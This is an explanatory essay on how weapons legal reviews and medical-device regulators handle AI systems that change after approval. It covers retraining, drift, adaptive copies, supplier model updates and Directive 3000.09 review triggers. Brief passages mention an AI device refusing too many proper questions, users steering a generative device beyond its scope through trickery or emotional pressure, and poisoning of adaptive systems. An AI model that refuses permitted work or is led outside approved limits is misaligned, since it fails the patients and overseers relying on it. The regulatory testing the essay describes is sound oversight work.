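# Reviewing AI Systems Whose Behavior Changes After Approval

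## What a review before deployment decides, and how systems change afterward

Armed forces and health regulators both examine a product before anyone relies on it. A state that wants a new missile has lawyers check whether using it would break international law. This is called a legal review, or an Article 36 review after the treaty article that requires it. A company that wants to sell a heart monitor needs authorization, which is permission from a regulator or certifying body to market a medical device. Both kinds of approval rest on the assumption that the product examined is the one that goes into service. Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, describes older weapons reviews as having "a natural finish line" because the rifle or shell that passed was the one used in war. Major modifications called for another review, but these were the exception.

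Review before deployment fits AI systems poorly. Most are machine-learning models, whose behavior comes from numerical weights learned from example data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Further training changes the weights and may change behavior that nobody meant to change. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, points out that even the order of the training examples can alter the result, and that engineers can't isolate what any single weight contributes. So reviewers learn how such a system behaves mainly by testing it, and the results apply to the version they tested.

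### Legal review of a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty has more than 170 member states, but many do not seem to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than twenty countries known to carry out reviews. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

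The duty to review covers more than munitions. Buchan counts software that suggests targets to human analysts, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, as a "means" of warfare, but not software that only helps an aircraft navigate. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusions.

Under *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the reviewer first looks for a specific ban, such as those on poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If there is none, the reviewer applies the general rules, asking whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is impossible to direct at a military target. American reviewers work from much the same questions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of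 Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by two US Army officers. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every abuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. Article 36 also doesn't require the reviewer to judge how well the weapon works, so one that often fails to fire can pass.

For many weapons, most of the legal work ends there, because the remaining rules, known as targeting law, depend on the situation and commanders apply them in the field. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule on precautions requires the commander to do what is feasible to reduce that harm. A rifle's design has little to do with whether a soldier can tell a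 fighter from a farmer. But when a weapon selects its own targets, software does part of the work of telling them apart, and the reviewer has to find out how well it does so. Lawand had already advised reviewers to consider these rules for a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a commander could hardly use lawfully in a crowded area.

The words "in some circumstances" let a reviewer approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for its use. Such conditions are operating limits, meaning the uses, users, targets, places and circumstances for which someone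 approved the system. These limits are only as reliable as the test results behind them, which came from one version of the software.

The results can mislead even for that version. Buchan thinks a good record at sparing civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if it has no technical explanation. The training data may also have been thin, biased or synthetic. If the engineers can't settle such doubts, Buchan expects tight limits on the weapon, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout its deployment.

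### Authorization of a medical device

A medical regulator decides whether a product is safe and works for its stated purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this, sorting devices by risk from class I to class III. Most of the lowest-risk devices skip review before sale. For a device of low or moderate risk that resembles one already on the market, the manufacturer uses the 510(k) process to show "substantial equivalence" to the older device, known as the predicate. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer files a De Novo request, which creates a new category of device if it succeeds. High-risk products need premarket approval (PMA). According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a 510(k) review is comparative, while a PMA requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective.

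Nearly all medical AI takes the comparative route. Kim puts the share at 96 percent, and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a quarterly count by the consultancy Innolitics, found that 84 of 86 new authorizations took it. Kim considers this a basic mistake. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently, so similar design is poor evidence of similar behavior. The FDA says that every 510(k) review also examines safety and performance data, and that the average submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages. The page count proves little, but the performance data partly answer Kim's objection, because a regulator can compare two models by their measured results even when their designs are uninformative. That comparison still depends on which data the manufacturer used, and it helps only as long as the model stays the same.

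The European Union relies on notified bodies, organizations that member states designate to assess products against its Medical Device Regulation, rather than a single agency like the FDA. The manufacturer of anything but the simplest devices applies to a notified body, which examines the technical documentation and the manufacturer's quality system. If the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the Union. AI products also come under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Notified bodies have had limited capacity. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a tracker of 35 notified bodies, of which only seven were offering audits within a year as of July 2023. Such waits are inconvenient for a new product and may be worse for one already in hospitals that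 needs a correction.

### A disguised tank and a new hospital

The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a West Point symposium in May 2025. An army has autonomous weapons whose sensors recognize tanks. The enemy puts tires on its tanks, and the sensors stop registering the tanks as military objectives. The army wants new software quickly, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months", because the enemy will soon try something else.

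A weapon that overlooks tanks works poorly, but it doesn't violate the law of war by overlooking them. The legal risk arises when the model is retrained to classify a tire-covered shape as a tank, because it might then also classify a truck carrying tires, or a farm vehicle, as a tank. Nobody would know without testing it on those vehicles.

In a hypothetical medical example, a company sells a program that flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route based on images from a handful of hospitals. A new hospital then buys the program, but it has different X-ray machines and older patients, and the program misses more cases there. The company retrains it on images from the new hospital, which improves its results there but could make it worse at the hospitals that were already using it. González and colleagues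 describe this kind of loss as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained further on new cases loses part of what it had learned from the old ones.

In the hospital, the failure is already a safety problem before the repair, because patients with collapsed lungs wait longer for a radiologist. But the company has stored images to test with and probably some weeks to do it, while an army under attack may have neither the test data nor the time.

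### How behavior changes after approval

Both repairs are updates, meaning deliberate changes to a system in service, whether by new code, retraining or a new underlying model. Usually the supplier makes them. A manufacturer that changes its own device can use a shorter procedure called a "Special" 510(k), and Innolitics counted twelve of these for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026. The changes went well beyond bug fixes and included the models' outputs and the patient populations they served. Retraining on new data seems to have been rarer. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices reported it. A supplier might also build its product on a general-purpose model, which is a large model usable for many tasks, and later move to a newer one. The screens could look the same even though almost everything behind them had changed. In American medicine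 this is still a future problem. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), no device on the FDA's list used a large language model or other generative AI as of September 2026.

Users can also change a system themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A hospital or a brigade with a few engineers may be able to do this. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) mentions researchers who publish their code so that clinics can train a model on their own patients' data. In the military, modern technology has made it easier than ever for front-line units to innovate, according to the Lieber Institute piece. After such changes, the supplier that went through the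 approval may know nothing about the version in use.

A system that learns in service adjusts its behavior from the data it processes, without anyone issuing an update. The literature calls such systems adaptive, and those with fixed weights locked. Hatherley and Sparrow point out a complication that earlier writers had mostly missed. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the copies grow apart until the same X-ray gets different answers at different hospitals. The regulator would then have to monitor every copy. Engineers can prevent this through federated learning, in which all the copies learn from pooled results, but it requires equipment that many hospitals lack and gives up some of the fit to local patients that made learning attractive.

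It isn't clear how pressing the problem of continued learning is. Buchan lists learning over a weapon's lifetime among the main difficulties for legal reviewers. Kim, writing in the same year about medicine, states that models capable of true continuous learning do not exist yet, and Hatherley and Sparrow reported in 2023 that regulators had approved only locked medical systems. Kim's claim depends on what counts as "true" continuous learning, since researchers have built wearable devices that adjust themselves to one patient's heart rhythm or blood sugar. Still, people deliberately make the vast majority of the changes that reviewers see in practice.

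Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs or surroundings, while the system itself stays exactly as approved. González and colleagues list the usual causes in radiology, including new scanners, different scan settings, a different mix of patients, and changes in how diseases appear. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change, as with images from an unfamiliar machine, and concept drift when the right answer for a given input changes. The tires on the tanks are a covariate shift that an enemy caused deliberately.

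People can also put an unchanged system to a new use. Pump Court Chambers note that using the same weapon in a different environment, or against a different class of target, can raise the legal questions again. In medicine, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, reused some software from an earlier model. Kim attributes the deaths the machine caused to this reuse, which the manufacturer had not fully checked for incompatibilities.

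Drift can be hard to distinguish from a new use, because the same software reading the same images can be either one, depending on the wording of the approval. If the FDA cleared the chest X-ray program for adult patients at any hospital, the program drifted when it reached the new hospital. If the clearance covered only certain X-ray machines, and the new hospital used others, the hospital was putting the program to a use the FDA had never cleared and was outside the operating limits from the first day.

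### The update problem

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) gave the "update problem" its usual name. After finding a medical algorithm safe and effective, a regulator must decide whether to authorize only the version it examined or "permit marketing of an algorithm that can learn and adapt to new conditions". They add that drugs and ordinary devices typically don't raise this question. Weapons reviewers now face it too, but they assess compliance with the law of war instead of safety and effectiveness.

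Freezing the system means that its test results continue to describe the software in use, and that doctors and soldiers can learn how it behaves. It also limits what an attacker can do. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that an attack on a locked system can spoil individual outputs, whereas an attacker who feeds bad data to an adaptive one can corrupt everything it does afterward.

But a frozen system can get worse. González and colleagues argue that image-reading models perform worse on new data over time until they become unreliable, because they are very sensitive to small differences in the images. Their evidence for this sensitivity is stronger than their evidence for the decline. They acknowledge that many medical AI products have been on the market for only a few years and have not yet shown a critical decline. The incentives they describe are a more immediate worry. Re-approval is slow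 and expensive, so small companies wait longer than they should to seek it, and by the time someone notices that a model's performance has dropped, the hospital has to stop using it until a new version arrives. A manufacturer that asks to replace its model also reveals that the current one has faults. The danger of freezing a military system is easier to see, because an enemy that finds a trick that works against it can keep using that trick.

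The FDA concedes in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach to devices was not designed for adaptive AI, and that many changes to AI products may need a review before release. Babic and colleagues doubt that the choice between locked and adaptive systems is the right one to debate. They see the central risks as drift, which also affects locked systems, and the instability of the models. They therefore wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans drawn up in advance for future changes. The FDA has since made such plans central to its policy. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a change plan, which describes future modifications and the tests they must pass, and have the agency approve it along with the device.

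## Recording exactly what was approved

To show that retraining hasn't made its X-ray program miss more collapsed lungs, the company needs the old version, so it can run both on the same images, or at least the old version's results and the images that produced them. If it kept neither, it can report how well the new program performs but not whether anything got worse. The army that retrains its tank sensors has the same problem. A test might show that the new model mistakes one farm vehicle in fifty for a tank. If nobody ran that test on the old model, the reviewer can't tell whether the update introduced the fault or the first review missed it, so the reviewer doesn't know whether going back to the old version would help.

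### What the record holds

A model number and a set of drawings are enough to identify a rifle, but an AI product has more parts that can change, often without any visible sign. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, mentions the underlying model, prompts (including the standing instructions a developer adds to every request), retrieval strategies (ways of looking up documents for the model to use), guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs), orchestration logic (the code that decides which step comes next) and the user interface.

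For the two running examples, a usable record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Chest X-ray program | Tank-recognition weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact file of weights, and any general-purpose model underneath | The same, for each unit that carries it |
| Training data | Hospitals, X-ray machines and patients behind the images | Vehicle types, terrain and weather; share of synthetic images |
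| Settings and prompts | The score at which the program flags an image | The score at which a shape counts as a tank |
| Connected tools | The image archive and the radiologist's worklist | Cameras, radar and the link to the firing system |
| Operating limits | Adults, on listed X-ray machines | Open country, away from civilian traffic |
| Test results | Missed cases and false alarms at each hospital, with the images | Errors on tanks, trucks and farm vehicles, with the test conditions |

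Settings are easy to overlook. If the X-ray program scores each image from 0 to 1 and the company lowers the score needed to flag an image from 0.8 to 0.6, the program will catch more collapsed lungs and raise more false alarms, even though its weights haven't changed.

The reliability of a version number depends on the person who assigns it. Engineers can also compute a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight does. If the hashes match, the hospital is running the file the regulator tested. If they differ, something has changed, but the hashes don't show whether the change matters. Outsiders can't compute a hash if the supplier doesn't share the weights.

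Weapons reviewers need much the same material. Buchan expects them to understand the training process, the test results, any computer modeling and the technical specification, and to consult the manufacturer if a private company developed the weapon. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could always do this for an AI system, since they may have no engineers to ask.

### Where a weapon ends

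A weapons reviewer also has to decide how much equipment the record covers. A missile may depend on its own sensor, on a radar some distance away and on a database of suspected targets at headquarters. A change to any of them can alter what the missile hits.

Buchan takes his test from a paper that the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted in 2017 to a United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons. Under this test, equipment belongs to a weapon system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. The paper's example is a targeting sensor that a state buys and installs as part of a missile system. The reviewer has to consider the sensor along with the missile. Buchan applies the test to radars, sensors and software that are critical to enabling an attack, so the model that recognizes tanks clearly meets it.

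He also applies it to Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system. Iron Dome identifies an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, works out when falling debris would do the least harm, decides whether to fire, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan sees one unbroken chain from identifying the target to engaging it, so he treats the whole system as the weapon. On that view, a new version of the software that predicts where rockets will land is a change to the weapon, even if the interceptor stays the same.

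Other definitions are narrower. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited a weapon system to the weapon and the components it needs to operate, but only those with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, this would include the warhead but not the software that chooses where to send it. American practice may be broader than this wording, but two armies with different definitions could buy the same drone and keep quite different records of what their lawyers had approved.

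States bound by Article 36 may also have to review equipment that is not part of a weapon, if it counts as a "means" of warfare. Buchan uses a definition that covers equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it, so he includes Lavender and similar software.

Lavender combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. Human analysts check the names, senior intelligence officers decide who is a target, and others plan when and how to attack. A companion system, Where's Daddy?, tracks those people to their homes. Buchan argues for reviewing such software even if it only gives advice and people make every decision to attack. Helping people identify enemy forces shapes the targeting process, Buchan says, and that is enough to affect the army's offensive capability.

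That seems right, and updates strengthen the argument. If a new version marked twice as many people, the same analysts would have half as much time for each name, so a human check that worked with the old version might be much less effective with the new one. It is still unclear which systems need review. Buchan cites commentators who would review any surveillance system that processes information "used in the targeting process", yet he exempts software that maps the battlefield, even though targeting often starts with a map.

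Klonowska, whom Buchan also cites, reaches the same result by arguing that decision-support systems should at least count as "methods" of warfare, meaning the general ways a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarms. Neither argument helps much in the United States, which according to Buchan reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means or methods more generally. An American equivalent of Lavender could therefore go into service without a weapons review, unless lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon.

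### Intended use, labeling and version numbers

For a medical device, the manufacturer's own claims mostly define what was approved. The intended use is the purpose the company offers the device for, which the FDA can infer from advertising and other statements as well as from the instructions. The indications for use are more specific and name the condition and the patients. The labeling, which includes the instructions as well as the label itself, lists the operating limits for doctors. A program that moves suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's list has a different intended use from one that diagnoses a collapsed lung, even if the two companies trained identical models.

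Recording exactly what was approved is harder when a device holds a conversation. The FDA addressed this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is concerned that a chat may begin with general information and gradually turn into directions about what the patient should do. The device can thus go beyond its intended use during a conversation, without any update.

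Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's position that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction. The agency suggests testing whether users can lead the device outside its approved scope through trickery, emotional pressure or a long conversation. A device that refuses too many proper questions would also fail. The record of operating limits for such a product has to include test conversations, because a label can't show the device's actual limits.

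Identifying the version is more routine. American devices carry a unique device identifier, part of which identifies the manufacturer and model. For stand-alone software, another part includes the version number, and users can find the identifier on a start-up screen or in a menu. A doctor who suspects a fault can therefore report which release the hospital was using. But the version number identifies what the manufacturer released, which may not fully describe what is running. The hospital's copy may have learned since then, or the program may send its questions to another company's model that has changed without a change in the version number.

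### Copies that learn different things

Hatherley and Sparrow call differences between hospitals' copies of a system at one moment "synchronic variation", and changes in a system over time "diachronic evolution". Variation between copies raises a separate problem of fairness, since the quality of patients' care can depend on which hospital they went to.

Making all the copies the same can also leave some patients worse off. Suppose one hospital's copy has adapted to its own patients and catches 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs, while another hospital's copy catches 88. A single shared version catches 90 at both. Patients now get equal treatment, but for every 100 cases the first hospital misses five more and the second misses only two fewer. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that uniformity can come at the expense of particular groups of patients, so designers and regulators have to weigh fairness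 against accuracy and the duty not to harm, though they offer no formula for doing so.

Variation also makes the system harder to use. A doctor has to judge how much to trust its output, and trusting it too much or too little can injure patients. Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors who work at several hospitals already cope with different equipment and customs, but they reply that a learning system may change faster than doctors can adapt. This reply works well for change over time but is less convincing for differences between hospitals, which could be large and still quite stable.

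Local staff can add to the divergence. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine doctors choosing what data to feed a system to steer it, much as people try to train Netflix's recommendations. Even if hospitals pool their learning, they may process their data differently before sharing it, which brings some of the variation back. Pooling is harder still for implants, because each one must send out what it has learned and accept changes from outside, which creates privacy risks and an opening for hackers. In many cases the practical choice is between tolerating the variation and not using a learning system.

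According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA had not approved any continuously learning device as of November 2024. Such devices could come to differ from site to site, and hospitals that fine-tune their own copies deliberately produce the same result. In either case, one record for the product isn't enough. Each site needs its own entry with the local weights, the data used to train them, and results on a set of test cases that all the sites share.

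Weapons could diverge in the same way. Ten ground vehicles might leave the factory with identical software and pass one legal review. If five then patrol a desert and five patrol a city, each learning from its own sensor data, the original test results may not describe any of them accurately after some months. The vehicle in one town may be worse at recognizing civilians than the vehicle in the next. If a vehicle then attacks a bus, investigators will want the weights it had at that moment, but those may have been destroyed along with the vehicle.

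Pooling what the vehicles learn would require radio links that an enemy will try to jam. An army could instead switch off learning in the field, bring the data home and issue one update to all ten. The vehicles would adapt more slowly, but the reviewer would have a single version to examine.

### Models that the supplier can change

Many companies build products on someone else's general-purpose model, also called a foundation model. Often the product sends each request to the supplier's computers and shows the user the response. The supplier can then change the model without the manufacturer doing anything or, possibly, knowing about it.

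The effects can go beyond accuracy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that outside models may influence what a device refuses to answer, its content policies, the format of its output and control over versions. For example, if a supplier tightened its rules on discussing drug overdoses, a poison-control assistant might stop answering the questions it was built to answer. Helsedirektoratet adds that device makers often have little information about an outside model's design, training methods or data, so they may be unable to fill in half of the record.

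Few authorized devices seem to have this problem yet. The Medical Futurist found none that used generative AI, but Innolitics points to one product that comes close. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a large language model for the conversation, with a fixed protocol inside.

The FDA's discussion paper mainly concerns future products. It contains 26 questions and no commitments. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the FDA does say what a reviewer should examine: "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone. The tests before marketing would then serve as a baseline, and a modified device would be tested again on the same capabilities. The FDA also asks whether it could accept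 more uncertainty before marketing if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterward.

Arnold & Porter explain that the FDA distinguishes changes the manufacturer makes, the model's continuing evolution, and updates by an outside model developer. For all of these, the agency is considering controls ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality files to FDA permission before the change takes effect. One possibility in between is the change plans it already approves for other AI devices. But a manufacturer can only plan for changes it knows about, and the FDA asks how it would detect a supplier's update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls.

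Innolitics proposed one such control to the FDA in 2024. The manufacturer runs a fixed set of tests every night, and a shift in the results suggests that the supplier has changed something. Innolitics sells this kind of engineering, and the method can detect only changes that affect the chosen tests, but it is still more dependable than waiting for the supplier to announce a change. The firm also advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice of updates and version pinning, in which the supplier keeps a named version available and unchanged.

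The FDA's own idea for filling the gaps is a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could, with permission, refer to the file in their applications. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of patients and commitments to give notice of updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its device works.

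The notice of updates may be the most valuable item, because the other items describe the model as it was on the day of filing. It also requires the most from the supplier. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company with millions of other customers may not want to slow its releases for a few device makers.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because they consider those companies best equipped to evaluate their own products. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between a hospital and a manufacturer, but it doesn't settle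 how the manufacturer and the model's supplier should divide it. The manufacturer may know little more about the model than the hospital does.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the FDA's plan to assess a device's "competency", somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants tests of specific tasks that show where a system is and isn't reliable. Whatever those members' interests, the results would make a better baseline than a general score, which can stay level while one task gets worse and another improves.

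A more basic difficulty, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write design inputs for a device whose answers vary and whose parts keep changing. Design inputs are written requirements for what a product must do, and a manufacturer normally derives its pass marks from them. Without them, a manufacturer could record every test result and still not know which results were good enough. Formal answers may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later.

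The US government has become stricter as a buyer of military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

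The clause covers what suppliers are able to do as well as what they do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still change it, even if the contract forbids this. The surest way to comply is for the government to run its own copy, which would also give legal reviewers a fixed version to record. The clause doesn't mention legal review, though, and the memorandum doesn't define a material change. A contracting officer could approve a small retraining that a weapons lawyer would have wanted to test. The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in the newest models quickly from several suppliers, and replacing one company's model with another's is a bigger change than most updates.

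The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* traces the clause to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

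Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it two to one on September 25, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. By itself, that argument would apply to almost any company that trains and updates the models it supplies, even one that has never altered a model already in use.

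In August, a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

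## Deciding whether a change needs a new review

A company that corrects a spelling mistake on the start-up screen of its X-ray program shouldn't need a new FDA review, but one that replaces the program's model should. Most updates fall between these extremes, so lawyers need a test, or trigger, to decide which ones require a new review. If the trigger is too broad, reviewers will have more work than they can handle, and if it is too narrow, a system can change so much that its approval no longer describes it.

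Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, so weapons lawyers ask whether a change has made an old weapon new. Medical regulators mostly ask whether the change could affect patients.

### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 doesn't define "new". States and scholars have proposed several tests that sound alike but can treat the same update differently.

Buchan collects the main statements on when a modified weapon needs review. Lawand's guide for the Red Cross covers an existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", as well as a weapon that has passed a legal review and "is subsequently modified". Any modification to a weapon that has already passed therefore seems to be enough to require a new review. Read literally, that would include repainting it. The British Ministry of Defence stated in 2016 that "any change" in a system's use or capability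 would lead to a further review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, refers to "significant changes". Buchan also cites the 1979 edition of US Army Regulation 27-53, which sets the Army's rules on weapons reviews, as support for reviewing modified weapons.

Buchan's own test is whether there has been a "material change", which he thinks lawyers have to judge case by case. He says software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if it is altered to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that engineers make smaller and lighter to save fuel does not, because it still does the same things.

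The drone shows how much the wording matters. If it burns less fuel, it can fly farther, and range is a capability, so the British test would seem to require a review that Buchan's does not. The extra range would usually make no legal difference, but it might if the drone could now fly beyond the reach of its radio link, where no operator could call off an attack.

The tank-recognition weapon is a harder case. After retraining, it still finds and attacks tanks, so its function is the same, but its capability has grown because it now recognizes tanks covered in tires. The lawyers worry most that it may also have started to attack farm vehicles, and neither "function" nor "capability" describes that change well. It would be more useful to ask whether the update could alter any finding the first review relied on, such as the error rate on civilian vehicles. Buchan's "material change" could be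 read this way, though his examples concern what a weapon does rather than how often it makes mistakes.

A weapon can also need a new review even if it has not changed. Buchan argues that a state must review its weapons again when its legal obligations change, which could happen if states agree to a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Some states already consider likely future law when they review a weapon. Buchan thinks they do this to save money, since there is little point in developing a weapon that the law may soon prohibit.

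### The five tests in Directive 3000.09

The most detailed trigger for weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Unless exempt, such a weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second approval at the same level before fielding. This "senior review" is a policy decision, separate from the lawyers' review.

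A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both stages again if it differs substantially in any of five respects. For the tank-recognition weapon, these might be:

- its algorithms, such as a retrained recognition model
- its missions, such as joining an attack instead of guarding a border
- its environments, such as towns instead of open country
- its targets, such as all armored vehicles instead of tanks alone
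- the countermeasures expected from the enemy, such as tires on the tanks

The difference also has to put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved", so the wording of the original approval matters as much as the update. If officials approved a weapon for use against "tanks in open country", retraining it to recognize disguised tanks arguably goes beyond what they considered. The same retraining stays within an approval for "armored vehicles, including disguised ones". An office that expects to issue many updates therefore has a reason to ask for broad wording at the start.

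All five tests concern modified weapons. If the enemy disguises its tanks and the army doesn't change the weapon's software, the countermeasures have changed but there is no new version to send for senior review. The directive handles this case by requiring the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Many weapons are exempt from the five tests. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

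The tank weapon is exempt if it is semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. So if a soldier picks out a formation and the weapon homes in on it, retraining the model doesn't lead to a senior review, even if the new software is more likely to confuse a tank with a truck driving alongside. If the weapon searches an area for anything that looks like a tank, the five tests apply.

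Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks or whether doing so goes beyond the group the operator selected. Two officers could therefore disagree about whether the same retrained swarm needs a senior review.

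A weapon can also move from one category to the other without new software. Anduril, an American defense company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Removing that step might take only an order and a change of settings. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

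Changes that aren't substantial don't have to go to the senior officials, but they may still need legal review and testing. The directive requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and this wording doesn't limit the reviews to substantial modifications. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing call for suitable tests to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. If an update alters how the weapon moves between operating states, for example from searching to engaging, the testers may have to test the whole system again. The tire update would therefore go to the testers in any case, to the lawyers on a plain reading of the directive, and to the senior officials only if it was substantial.

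This arrangement makes sense, since most updates don't need the Vice Chairman's attention. But the services decide which weapons to submit, and a working group of officials advises them only when asked. The directive requires a written record when a service decides that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, but not when it decides that an update is too small to need a new review.

The Pentagon may have little experience with the test for modified weapons. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

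### The revision that NSPM-11 ordered

The directive may already be out of date. In its June 5, 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The policy dates from 2012, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it has never had a fixed schedule for revision before.

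The deadline for the update was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated it as unfinished. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret. The latest publicly known wording on modified weapons is from 2023.

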